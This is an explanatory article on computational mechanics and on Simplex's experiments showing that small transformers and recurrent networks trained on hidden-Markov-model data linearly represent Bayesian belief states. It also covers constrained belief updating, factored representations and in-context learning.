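# Computational mechanics and belief-state geometry at the ILIAD conferences

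## The theory: what an ideal predictor has to keep track of

ILIAD is a yearly conference in Berkeley on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A recurring subject there is computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues have developed since the 1980s. Adam Shai, who comes from neuroscience, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded the research organisation Simplex in 2024 to apply the theory to neural networks. They train small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next token of a sequence. Their main finding is that the network's internal activations come to represent the beliefs that an ideal predictor would hold about the sequence's hidden source.

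### Tokens, the residual stream and hidden Markov models

A token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model it is a word or a piece of a word, and in the examples below it is a 0 or a 1. A network trained to predict the next token reads a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next one. The training penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. Over enough data, a predictor gets the lowest average penalty by outputting the true probabilities given everything it has read.

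A transformer predicts the next token using a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector, with attention layers bringing in information from earlier positions, and a final step converts it into probabilities. Training optimizes only these probabilities, so what else the vector should contain is far from obvious. This is hard to find out using ordinary text, because nobody knows the true process that generates it.

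Shai and Riechers therefore use hidden Markov models (HMMs) as artificial sources. An HMM moves at random between unseen states and emits a visible token at each move. The Even process, for example, has two states. In the first, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and moves to the second, with equal probability. In the second, it always emits 1 and moves back, so the number of 1s between any two consecutive 0s is always even, as in 0110011110. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that HMMs are as expressive as any class of generators if infinitely many hidden states are allowed.

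### Causal states and the epsilon-machine

Suppose an observer knows exactly how the Even process works and wants to predict its output. Once a 0 has appeared, the observer only needs to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next token is certainly 1, and if it is even, the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Remembering the entire past would also work, but the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with length, and twenty binary tokens can form about a million different strings. A fixed window of recent tokens is not enough, because when it contains only 1s, the observer can't tell whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even.

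Computational mechanics generalizes this. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for continuations of every length. The current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state, so the observer never needs the earlier tokens again. If two pasts give the same probabilities for all futures, they still do after a 0 follows each of them, because those probabilities already cover the futures that begin with 0. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them on each token make up the epsilon-machine. For the Even process, it has two states, one for each parity.

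Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no other way of sorting pasts predicts better than the causal states. Any sorting that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory, measured as the entropy of the states in bits. If it needs no more memory than the causal states, it is the same sorting, except possibly for pasts with probability zero. The proofs assume that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time, and that its probabilities are known exactly. The second assumption excludes learning, which is the main part of training a network.

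The idea came out of chaos theory. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, traces it to the study of turbulence in the 1970s, when physicists suspected that disorderly flow came from simple equations whose solutions settle onto a "strange attractor", an intricate shape in the space of the system's possible states. Experimenters had no view of that space. They had a string of velocity measurements from one point in a fluid. Around 1980 physicists, Crutchfield among them, found ways to rebuild the attractor's geometry from such a string. The natural next step was to extract the equations of motion as well. That worked when the researcher happened to pick a suitable mathematical form in advance, and otherwise it failed without giving any hint of a better choice. To get rid of the guess, Crutchfield borrowed from automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines,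 and in 1989 he and Karl Young defined a system's states purely by what they imply about its future. He chose the name as an extension of "statistical mechanics": he wanted to describe how a system stores and processes information as well as its statistics. (Engineers use the same name for something unrelated, the simulation of Newtonian mechanics on computers.)

Others had arrived at much the same construction. Cosma Shalizi (2016), in *Prediction Processes*, counts at least six independent inventions, the most complete by the probabilist Frank Knight in 1975, and reports that Peter Grassberger disputes Crutchfield's priority based on a 1986 paper. Shalizi, once Crutchfield's student, also warns about the word "causal". The construction concerns forecasting a process from observations, which is a separate question from what would happen if somebody intervened in it.

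### Updating a belief

The recurrent causal states of an epsilon-machine apply to an observer who has seen an unlimited past. A network starting on a new sequence has seen no past tokens, so even if it has learned perfectly how the source works, it has to infer the source's current hidden state from the tokens as they arrive.

A belief state is the observer's probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens seen so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the rule for updating it as

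η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

This update applies Bayes' rule to one token at a time. The current belief η is a row of probabilities with one entry per hidden state, η′ is the new belief, and x is the token that has just arrived. Each token has its own matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The product ηT(x) therefore lists, for each hidden state, the probability that x arrives and the source ends up there. The bold 1 at the end of the denominator is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up the entries of ηT(x). The sum is the probability the observer gave to x before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1.

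Shai and colleagues use the example of the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states. S0 emits 0 and moves to S1. S1 emits 1 and moves to SR. SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S0. With the states in that order, the rows of T(0) are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 0, 0), and the rows of T(1) are (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 0, 0).

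An observer who has seen nothing does not know where in the cycle the source is, so the starting belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is a 0, it cannot have come from S1. S0 always emits a 0 and then moves to S1, while SR emits a 0 half the time and then moves to S0. The product ηT(0) is therefore (1/6, 1/3, 0), and dividing it by the sum of its entries, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the next symbol is a 1, it must have come from S1, the only one of the two remaining states that can emit a 1, and the source then moves to SR. The product is (0, 0, 2/3), and dividing by 2/3 gives (0, 0, 1), so after "01" the observer knows that the source is in SR.

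Working through every other sequence in the same way yields seven belief states and no more:

| Shortest run of tokens that leads there | Belief (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 |

The mixed-state presentation is an HMM whose states are all the reachable beliefs and whose transitions are the token-driven moves between them. In this example, the observer passes through some of the first four rows, reaches certainty after at most three tokens, and then cycles through the last three rows forever.

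Riechers and colleagues use the mixed-state presentation to calculate how fast an ideal predictor's uncertainty falls as it reads more tokens. For the Zero-One-Random process, the average uncertainty is 1 bit about the first token, about 0.92 bits about the second and 0.67 bits about the third. From the fourth token on it stays at 0.33 bits, because one token in three is a coin flip that context can't help predict.

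A belief can also be represented as a point. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, which fix a point in a triangle called the probability simplex. With four hidden states the simplex is a tetrahedron, and each further state adds a dimension. Each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The starting belief is at the centre of the triangle, the belief after "0" is on the edge two thirds of the way from the S0 corner to the S1 corner, and the belief after "01" is at the SR corner. The pattern that all the belief states form is the belief-state geometry of the process, and experimenters can look for this specific pattern inside a network.

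### Why the next token is not enough

The first and last rows of the table have the same entry in the right-hand column. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after "01". If only next-token probabilities mattered, a predictor could treat the two situations as one.

They differ one step later. After "01" the source emits its random bit and returns to S0, so the token after next is certainly 0. At the start, the token after next is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The contexts "10" and "01" show more clearly why a predictor has to keep such situations separate. After either one, the next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the token after that must be 1 in the first case ("100") and 0 in the second ("010"). A predictor that stored both contexts as the same memory would predict the next token equally well, but after seeing the 0 it could not tell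 which token must follow.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) give the general result in *Computational Mechanics*, the journal version of the theory. Shalizi and Shalizi restate it in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* with two conditions on a memory of the past. The memory must be good enough to predict the next token optimally, and it must be recursive, meaning that the old memory and the latest token alone determine the new memory. A memory that meets both conditions contains everything in the past that is relevant to the whole future.

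The probability of any continuation is the probability of its first token, times that of its second given the first, and so on. By the first condition, the memory at each step gives the correct probability for the next token. By the second, the present memory and the tokens that follow determine every later memory. The present memory therefore fixes the probability of every continuation, and two pasts that lead to the same memory must give every continuation the same probability. So a predictor that always predicts the next token optimally must distinguish any two pasts that give some continuation different probabilities.

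The conclusion fails without the second condition. The 1999 preprint notes that an observer who only has to predict the next few symbols can merge causal states that give the same predictions for those symbols, and so use less memory.

A recurrent neural network meets the second condition by design, because it reads tokens one by one and carries forward only its own internal state. If it predicts the next token optimally, that state must contain everything relevant to the whole future. A transformer need not meet the condition, because its attention layers can look back at earlier positions. In principle, it could drop the difference between "10" and "01" at the second token and recover it at the third by consulting the earlier tokens again. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They use the theorem to motivate the hypothesis that the relevant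 information will be present somewhere across the layers of the residual stream at each position. Riechers put it more loosely, without the second condition, in AXRP's episode *36*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, where he said that doing as well as possible at next-token prediction implies predicting the entire future as well as possible.

Even for recurrent networks, the theorem leaves questions that need experiments to answer. It applies to perfect predictors, and trained networks only come close. It also constrains which information a network holds but not how the network represents it. A network could satisfy the theorem with the beliefs so scrambled that no simple map from the activations would recover the triangle.

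### Predicting takes more than generating

Generating the Zero-One-Random process takes three states, but predicting it without knowing the initial state takes seven. An observer needs the four extra belief states while working out which state the generator is in. They are temporary, because the observer soon becomes certain. With some other processes, the observer never stays certain.

An ideal predictor can need infinitely many states even when the source has only two. Suppose state A always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. State B either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. After a 0, the observer knows that the source is in A. If 1s follow, the observer's probabilities for A and B are (1/2, 1/2) after the first, (1/3, 2/3) after the second, (1/4, 3/4) after the third, and so on without end. The probability that the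 next token is 0 is half the probability of B, so it keeps changing (1/4, then 1/3, then 3/8), and no two of these beliefs can be merged. This happens because state A can emit the same token whether it stays or moves to B, so the observer can't tell from the token where the source went.

So the epsilon-machine, although the smallest model for optimal prediction, can be much larger than the smallest model that generates the same data. Shalizi notes in *Prediction Processes* that an observer using a smaller generator ends up holding distributions over its states, and that those distributions correspond to the causal states. For one three-state process that Shai and colleagues studied, the infinitely many belief states form a fractal in the triangle.

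On AXRP, Riechers compared prediction to a fox hunting a mouse. The mouse may follow simple rules, but the fox has to predict the mouse rather than act like one, and that may take a bigger brain. He argued that language models likewise have a harder task than writing like humans, because they are trained to predict human writers. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the theory describes the memory needed for perfect prediction, and a real model can predict less well with much less memory. In the same interview, Shai said that researchers in neuroscience, his old field, used to treat the generative model as the substance of prediction and the inference on top of it as a detail. He included himself in this, and said the inference can have a far richer structure than the generative model.

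Riechers also considers the epsilon-machine less important for neural networks than its prominence in the literature suggests, and he attributes that prominence to the history of the field. He cares more about the mixed-state presentation, which describes how beliefs update from the first token onwards and does not require a stationary source. When the source is stationary, some belief states recur forever, and these are the causal states of the epsilon-machine. In the Zero-One-Random process, they are the last three rows of the table. They exclude the four beliefs an observer can hold while still working out its position in the cycle. A transformer has to work out its position anew in every sequence, so the recurrent states alone would omit part of what it has to compute. Riechers still sees some use for them when the input is long and steady, as it is well into a long book.

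## Experiments on small transformers: are the belief states there?

The theorem covers perfect predictors, so finding out what a trained transformer stores requires an experiment. Shai and Riechers ran one with Sarah Marzen, Lucas Teixeira and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. They announced the result in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, and presented the full paper that December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

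### Reading beliefs out of the activations

Shai and colleagues used a very small transformer, with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a window of ten tokens. They trained it only to predict the next token in sequences drawn from an HMM they had specified. Then they ran every possible input through the network and recorded the residual stream at each position. Because they knew the HMM, they could also calculate the correct belief for each input with Bayes' rule.

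This gave them a long list of pairs, each made up of an activation vector a and a belief b. They used ordinary linear regression to find the weight matrix W and the constant vector c that bring

b ≈ Wa + c

as close as possible to holding for all the pairs at once, measured by squared error.

The map is linear plus a constant, so it can only stretch, rotate, flatten and shift what is already in the activations. If it produces the correct beliefs, the transformer did the rest of the computing. A more flexible function, such as a second neural network, could compute the beliefs from any activations that preserved the input tokens, so its success would reveal little about the transformer.

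### Mess3 and its fractal

The first test process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Under the published matrices, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other two with probability 0.075 each. The tokens are good but imperfect evidence about the state, so the observer never becomes certain of it.

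The observer's belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and an A moves it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would then move it to about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), and a B to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order of the tokens matters, since "BA" leads to (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

The fractal comes from applying the belief updates repeatedly. The update for A maps the whole probability simplex to a smaller triangle near the corner for A's matching state, because after an A that state has a probability of at least 0.37, whatever the observer believed before. The updates for B and C produce two more small triangles at the other corners. The three overlap at their sides and leave a hole in the middle. Applying the updates again puts three shrunken copies of this figure into the original triangle, and every further token repeats the process. In the limit, the figure repeats itself at ever smaller scales. The latest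 token determines which of the large copies the belief is in, the token before it determines the smaller copy within that one, and older tokens determine finer details.

One reader tried to recompute this figure from the original post and got three copies that did not overlap. The post had left out the process's parameters. When Shai supplied them, the figures matched.

Shai and colleagues looked at the trained network's residual stream after the last layer, just before the network converts it into probabilities. They found a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which means a typical error of about 0.02 for probabilities between 0 and 1.

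A cloud of points in 64 dimensions can be projected onto many planes, so a search might find almost any shape. To test this, they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, and fitted the map again. The map now sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations contain no information about the assigned points. They also fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was about the same. Overfitting was unlikely anyway, because the map has only 195 parameters and there are 88,572 possible inputs of one to ten tokens, with three choices for each token.

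The third control used snapshots of the network during training. The fractal lacked detail at the start and sharpened gradually, while the fit error and the prediction error fell together. The architecture and the random starting weights therefore do not produce the fractal by themselves.

One commenter on the original post suspected that the fractal was largely a plotting artifact, created by an extra step that converted the activations into distributions and would make any smooth set of points look fractal. Shai replied that a single linear projection produces the picture directly, and after checking added that even the constant c is unnecessary. The commenter withdrew the criticism. Shai also pointed out that an HMM picked at random will often have a fractal belief-state geometry. He had chosen Mess3 because such an intricate shape made the prediction easy to falsify.

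### Is it only accurate prediction?

Another objection in the comments on the post by Shai and colleagues is stronger. In Mess3, the next-token probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief. The matrices imply that if the observer gives a state probability p, the matching token comes next with probability about 0.66p + 0.11. A plot of the correct next-token probabilities is therefore the same fractal, about a third smaller. Any network that predicts Mess3 well has to produce those probabilities at its output, so the fractal in the last layer may show little more than that the network predicts well.

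The objection has a small gap. A transformer's final step converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them, so accurate prediction requires the logarithms of the probabilities to be linear in the last layer's normalized activations. The experiment recovered the probabilities themselves, which is slightly more than accurate prediction requires, but it is weak evidence that the network tracks anything beyond the next token.

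The original post made the problem easy to overlook, because Shai and his co-authors used the Zero-One-Random process to explain that different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction, then reported an experiment on Mess3, where every belief gives a different prediction. In a review of the post about 600 days later, Shai wrote that the most concrete change he would make was to add the missing second experiment. He added that a team at Simplex was testing more precisely whether networks represent the far future or only the next token. Mess3 has nevertheless remained the standard illustration, and Simplex (2025) used it again in a progress report.

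The commenter who raised the objection also suggested the remedy, a process with more hidden states than tokens. With only two tokens, the next-token prediction is a single number, which cannot determine a belief over five states.

### Random-Random-XOR

The paper includes such a process, Random-Random-XOR, which emits two random bits, then their XOR (1 if the bits differ, 0 if they match), and then starts again. Of its five hidden states, one comes before the first bit, two record the first bit, and two record what the third token has to be. Any two tokens are uncorrelated, so the pattern only shows up in groups of three.

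For an observer who knows where the source is in its cycle, the first bit is a coin flip, and so is the second, whether the first was 0 or 1. Three of the five hidden states therefore give the same 50/50 prediction for the next token. But a predictor has to remember the first bit, because the first two bits together determine the third token. The process has 36 belief states, including those in which the observer is uncertain of the hidden state, and many of them share the same next-token predictions.

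Shai and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on this process and repeated the fit. It failed in every individual layer, including the last. When they joined the activations of all the layers at a position into one long vector, the 36 belief states appeared in the right arrangement.

They then tested whether beliefs or next-token predictions better explain the arrangement. For each pair of belief states, they measured the distance between the two in the network's representation and compared it with the distance between the true beliefs and with the distance between the correct next-token predictions. The belief distances accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances (R² = 0.95), and the next-token distances accounted for 31% (R² = 0.31). In Mess3, as the objection implies, both kinds of distance matched well.

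The 0.95 should be read with some caution, because the distances appear to be those between the fitted points, and the map that produced those points was chosen to match the beliefs. The fit also had more freedom than in Mess3, since joining the layers gives a few hundred activations per input, while Random-Random-XOR can produce only about a thousand different strings of up to ten tokens. Some of the combined layers' advantage could come from having more numbers to fit with, and the published hold-out and shuffle tests concern Mess3. Still, overfitting alone is unlikely to produce 0.95, and it would not explain why this fit's error also fell as the network's predictions improved. No linear map can compute XOR from its inputs, so the transformer must have done the nonlinear part.

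Even with those reservations, this is much better evidence than the fractal. The theorem has a loophole for transformers because they can look back at earlier tokens, but this network still kept the distinctions in its activations at each position, spread over several layers.

### Why the last layer can drop a distinction

The last layer's output at a position is used only to produce the next-token probabilities there. Later positions get information from earlier ones through attention, and each attention layer takes as input the residual stream entering that layer. No attention layer follows the last one, so its output can't help with later predictions. If two beliefs give the same next-token probabilities, the network can merge them in that output without making its predictions worse. In Mess3, every belief gives different probabilities, so the last layer has to keep them all distinct.

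This explains why the distinctions may vanish at the end, but it doesn't explain why no earlier layer holds them all. Shai and colleagues don't explain that in detail, though they mention *Future Lens*, an earlier study of language models in which information about more distant tokens was easiest to read from the middle layers.

Training on the next token can favour information about later tokens because the activations at one position feed into the predictions at the following positions. Training to reduce errors in those predictions therefore also adjusts what the network stores at the earlier position. Commenters on the post by Shai and colleagues disagreed about how strong this effect is outside toy problems. One cited a study as evidence that language models are not optimized for later tokens in this way. Another thought the same study showed a clear effect on artificial data that require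 it, but left open how much ordinary text requires it.

### Recurrent networks and a transformer built by hand

Commenters disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called it a straightforward consequence of the good regulator theorem from control theory, which holds, roughly, that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. When pressed for a precise statement, the commenter sketched an argument that an ideal predictor's internal state must contain the probabilities of the hidden states given the observations. Others replied that the theorem has no bearing on how a network encodes those probabilities, and the commenter agreed that the success of a linear map was new. A supporter of computational mechanics in the same thread went further, writing that the result could not have come out differently to anyone who understands causal states.

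A transformer can predict perfectly without representing the belief-state geometry linearly. In June 2024 Simplex ran a hackathon on computational mechanics with Apart, which organises AI safety research sprints, and PIBBSS, a research programme with which several of the paper's authors were affiliated. Shai and colleagues cite two of the entries. In one, Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly, and the belief-state geometry is not linearly represented in this network. The linear representation that ordinary training arrives at is therefore a result of the training, and the paper does not prove that training must produce one. Goldstein's network also means that a failed linear fit in another network would not show that the beliefs are absent.

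In the other entry, Keenan Pepper found the belief-state geometry in the hidden states of recurrent networks trained on the processes from the paper. The theorem applies most directly to such networks. Pepper's result also shows that the geometry isn't peculiar to attention. Shai and colleagues call their finding architecture-independent on this basis, which is generous given that the evidence covers only two kinds of network.

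The beliefs' particular form also needs explaining, because the network is never given the hidden states and infinitely many HMMs generate exactly the same sequences. The paper's answer is that every process has one canonical description in terms of the probabilities of all its possible futures. The probability of any continuation is a weighted sum of the entries of the belief, with fixed weights that come from the HMM. If the HMM has no superfluous states, the belief is therefore a compact set of coordinates for all these probabilities. A network that stored the probabilities linearly, in any coordinates, would pass the test even if nothing in it corresponded to the hidden states themselves.

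### What a linear fit cannot show

A successful fit shows that the beliefs can be recovered from the activations with the right map. It does not show whether the network uses them, and Shai and colleagues state that they did not test this. They also did not test whether the network computes each belief from the previous one by anything like Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later found, in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, that the intermediate fractals in simple transformers differ from those of an ideal predictor.

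One commenter suggested changing the residual stream so that it encodes a different belief, then checking whether the predictions change accordingly. Shai answered that the team had not tried this but wanted to. The test would prove little in the last layer of the Mess3 network, because the output depends directly on those activations. Random-Random-XOR would allow a stronger test. Just after the first bit, one could swap the activations for "the first bit was 0" with those for "the first bit was 1". The prediction for the second bit should stay at 50/50, and the prediction for the third should flip. Because the representation is spread across layers, the swap would have to cover several of them at once.

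The Mess3 beliefs take up two of the activations' 64 dimensions, and the regression discards whatever lies outside them, so the fit also doesn't show what the rest of the activations contain. A commenter asked whether the network would still perform as well with everything else removed, and Shai replied that someone should run that experiment. Another wondered how a network would handle two independent three-state sources, which can also be described as a single nine-state source. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues have since reported in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) that transformers learn to keep such parts in separate subspaces.

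Finally, the method requires knowing the HMM in advance. Shai and colleagues could label every activation with its correct belief because they had written the HMM themselves, with at most five states and three tokens. A reader of the original post asked whether one could instead start from a network trained on ordinary text and recover the HMM from its activations. The reply was that this should be possible in principle but might be difficult in practice, and that the team had not tried it.

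## How networks compute beliefs, and the search in language models

The linear fits show that small transformers hold the correct beliefs, but not how they compute them. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, so the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it can't use the finished belief at one position to compute the belief at the next. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a transformer computes beliefs despite this constraint. They trained single-layer transformers on Mess3 with a range of settings.

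### Updating beliefs in parallel

In each transformer layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a small feedforward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. For every position, an attention head computes a weighted sum of "value vectors", one from each position up to and including the current one. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on the token at its position and the position itself, so it can carry only the information that token provides on its own. Under Bayes' rule, however, a token's effect depends on what the observer already believes.

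Piotrowski and colleagues derived the form that belief updating takes under this restriction, and called it constrained belief updating:

r = π + Σₛ [b(zₛ)Tᵈ⁻ˢ − π]

Here r is the constrained belief at position d, and π is the belief before any token. The term b(zₛ) is an observer's belief immediately after seeing only the token zₛ. The matrix T holds the probabilities of moving between hidden states, whatever token comes out, so multiplying by it d − s times carries that belief forward to the current position. Subtracting π leaves the correction that this one token would justify. The formula adds up these corrections for the positions s from 1 to d.

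In Mess3, each multiplication by T shrinks a correction by the factor 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. In the paper's main example x is 0.15, and each state emits its matching token with probability α = 0.6 and either of the others with probability 0.2. A single A then gives the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of about +0.27 for A's state and −0.13 for each of the others. One token later 55% of that correction remains, and two tokens later 30%. The two kinds of updating give these beliefs:

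| Tokens seen | Ideal belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| AB | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) |
| AA | (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) | (0.75, 0.13, 0.13) |
| AAA | (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) | (0.83, 0.09, 0.09) |

After a long run of As, the ideal probability of A's state levels off at 0.82 and the constrained one at 0.93. In the 2024 experiment's settings, the tokens are better evidence and the states last longer, so two As would already give a constrained "probability" of 1.29. The entries of a constrained belief still add up to 1, but they can be negative or greater than 1. Plotted for all sequences, the constrained beliefs form their own fractal, which can differ considerably from the ideal one and extend outside the triangle.

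### What the theory got right

Matching the formula to the arithmetic of an attention head gives three predictions. The attention weight on a token should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x for each step back, whichever tokens are involved. The value vectors for the three tokens should point towards the three corners of the triangle. Each token's embedding, the vector that enters the layer, should be parallel to its value vector. The trained networks matched these predictions, except that the embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the predicted one. Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

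The prediction about the number of heads is harder to dismiss as a description fitted after the fact. If x is above 1/3, the source tends to leave its state at every step. An A then makes A's state likely now but unlikely one step later, so the correction a token contributes has to change sign with each step back. One head cannot do this because its attention weights are never negative, but two heads can if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one covers the even distances and the other the odd ones. At these settings, networks with one head predicted worse and formed an incomplete version of the geometry, while networks with two heads learned the predicted arrangement.

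To see the intermediate fractal, the team examined the residual stream between attention and the MLP with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the correct beliefs. The resulting figure closely matched the constrained beliefs for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well the further α lay outside that range. (The 2024 experiment used 0.85.) After the MLP, the ideal fractal appeared. The MLP evidently stretches and compresses the first figure into the second, but the theory has no equation for this step, so it explains attention in detail and only describes the rest. The conference version by Piotrowski and colleagues extends the analysis to deeper networks, whose later layers refine the beliefs. All these results come from toy data generated by one family of processes.

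### Too many hidden states

A belief over three hidden states takes up two dimensions. The process that generates ordinary text must have far more states, because many things vary at once, including the topic, the grammar of the sentence and who is speaking. If a process consists of N independent parts with three states each, the whole has 3ᴺ states, and a belief over them needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions. With eight parts that is 6,560, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream in Qwen3.5-9B, a current open language model. With twenty parts it is about 3.5 billion.

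Storing a separate belief about each part takes far fewer dimensions. Suppose an observer of two independent three-state sources holds the beliefs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The probability that both sources are in their first state is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the other eight combinations follow similarly. Four free numbers therefore determine a joint belief that would take eight dimensions to store directly. For N three-state parts, this factored representation needs 2N dimensions, or 40 for the twenty parts. A linear map cannot multiply these beliefs together, so a linear fit to the joint belief would generally miss the factored representation, and an experimenter has to know the parts and look for each one.

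Factoring loses no information as long as the parts are conditionally independent, meaning that after seeing a token, the observer can update its belief about each part separately. The parts may still influence one another's output. If the tokens create correlations between the beliefs, storing them separately loses information.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues tested whether a network learns a joint or a factored representation. They ran five sources in parallel, each needing two dimensions, and gave every combination of the five outputs its own token, 432 in all, with nothing in a token to show that it had five components. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. The main network had four layers and a residual stream of 120 dimensions. The team repeated the test with residual streams of up to 480 dimensions, enough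 to hold the joint representation.

Linear fits recovered the beliefs about all five sources. Before training, capturing 95% of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions. By the end of training, it took 11. The predictions were 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint one. To see whether the sources had separate subspaces, the team varied one source's output while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five sets of activations added up to 14, and the pooled set took up 12, so they overlapped only slightly. The separation began in the token embeddings, before any attention.

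The demands of next-token prediction alone are a simpler reason to expect some of this. The probability of a token here is the product of five probabilities, one per source, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Because a transformer's output layer works with logarithms, storing the terms separately would help it predict the next token accurately. Shai and colleagues also chose sources for which the belief and the next-output probabilities determine each other, so the experiment distinguishes factored from joint storage but does not test whether the network stores information beyond what it needs to predict the next token.

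Their noise experiment is better evidence that networks are biased toward factoring. With some probability, a random token replaced the real one, and an observer could not tell when this had happened. Because a token's five components are either all genuine or all random, the observer's beliefs about the sources become correlated, which makes a factored representation less accurate. The networks' activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten when there was little noise and slowly expanded when there was more. Recurrent networks gave partly similar results, though the pattern was less clear in larger ones. Shai and colleagues call it plausible that large models factor in the same way, but they do not test one.

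*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the factored form to sources that react to each other. Each source is an agent whose output is the other's input. For two agents with three internal states and three possible actions each, the factored form takes 10 dimensions instead of 26. Trained transformers represented both agents' beliefs almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Fernando Rosas and Alexander Boyd worked on both this paper and the factored one.

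Ehrlich and colleagues also ran the kind of intervention that was missing in 2024. They replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different token sequence, then compared the network's prediction with what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between the two, but it did not work for every process they tried, and the score covers only the next token. They also found that merging tokens can disrupt the factoring and force the network to use more dimensions. This matters for text because nobody knows whether its tokens keep the relevant parts separate. This work also uses toy data.

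### Beliefs that are not probabilities over states

Factoring doesn't help with a single source that needs infinitely many hidden states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that networks represent some of these sources more compactly using the mathematics of quantum theory, though no quantum physics takes place in the network.

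The states of an HMM are mutually exclusive, so certainty about each one is a separate corner of the probability simplex. Simplex explains in its July 2025 progress report that dropping this requirement allows belief states to form other shapes. An HMM would need infinitely many states to generate one test source, the Bloch Walk, but a single qubit, the smallest quantum memory, is enough. The Bloch Walk's belief states lie in a flat disc. Another source, the Moon process, has no finite HMM or quantum description but has a finite one in a still more general theory, and its belief states form a crescent. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on such sequences developed these compact shapes.

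A belief is a set of coordinates for the probabilities of all futures, but the coordinates need not be probabilities themselves. Beliefs can also form a disc, which complicates the search in language models because a search for triangles and tetrahedra would miss it.

### Working out the source from the prompt

Language models can pick up a new pattern from the prompt without any change to their weights. Riechers and colleagues explain this in-context learning as updating beliefs about which source is producing the data. Training data come from many sources, so a good predictor has to infer which source is active as well as what state that source is in.

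They tested this on coin tosses. In the progress report's example, the training data come from 29 coins whose probabilities of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30 in equal steps. Suppose the current sequence comes from the fair coin. Before the first toss, an ideal predictor gives heads and tails equal probability and has an expected loss of 1 bit, the best possible. If the first toss is heads, the coins biased towards heads become more likely, so the predictor gives heads a probability of about 0.66 and its expected loss on the next toss rises to 1.07 bits. The loss returns to 1 bit only over a longer sequence. Trained networks showed the same temporary rise, and it was larger and lasted longer in networks trained on more coins. With many coins, the average loss fell as a power of the sequence length, as it does in language models. Simplex notes that grammatical structure in a single source can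 also produce such a curve, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the curve in language models comes from a mixture of sources.

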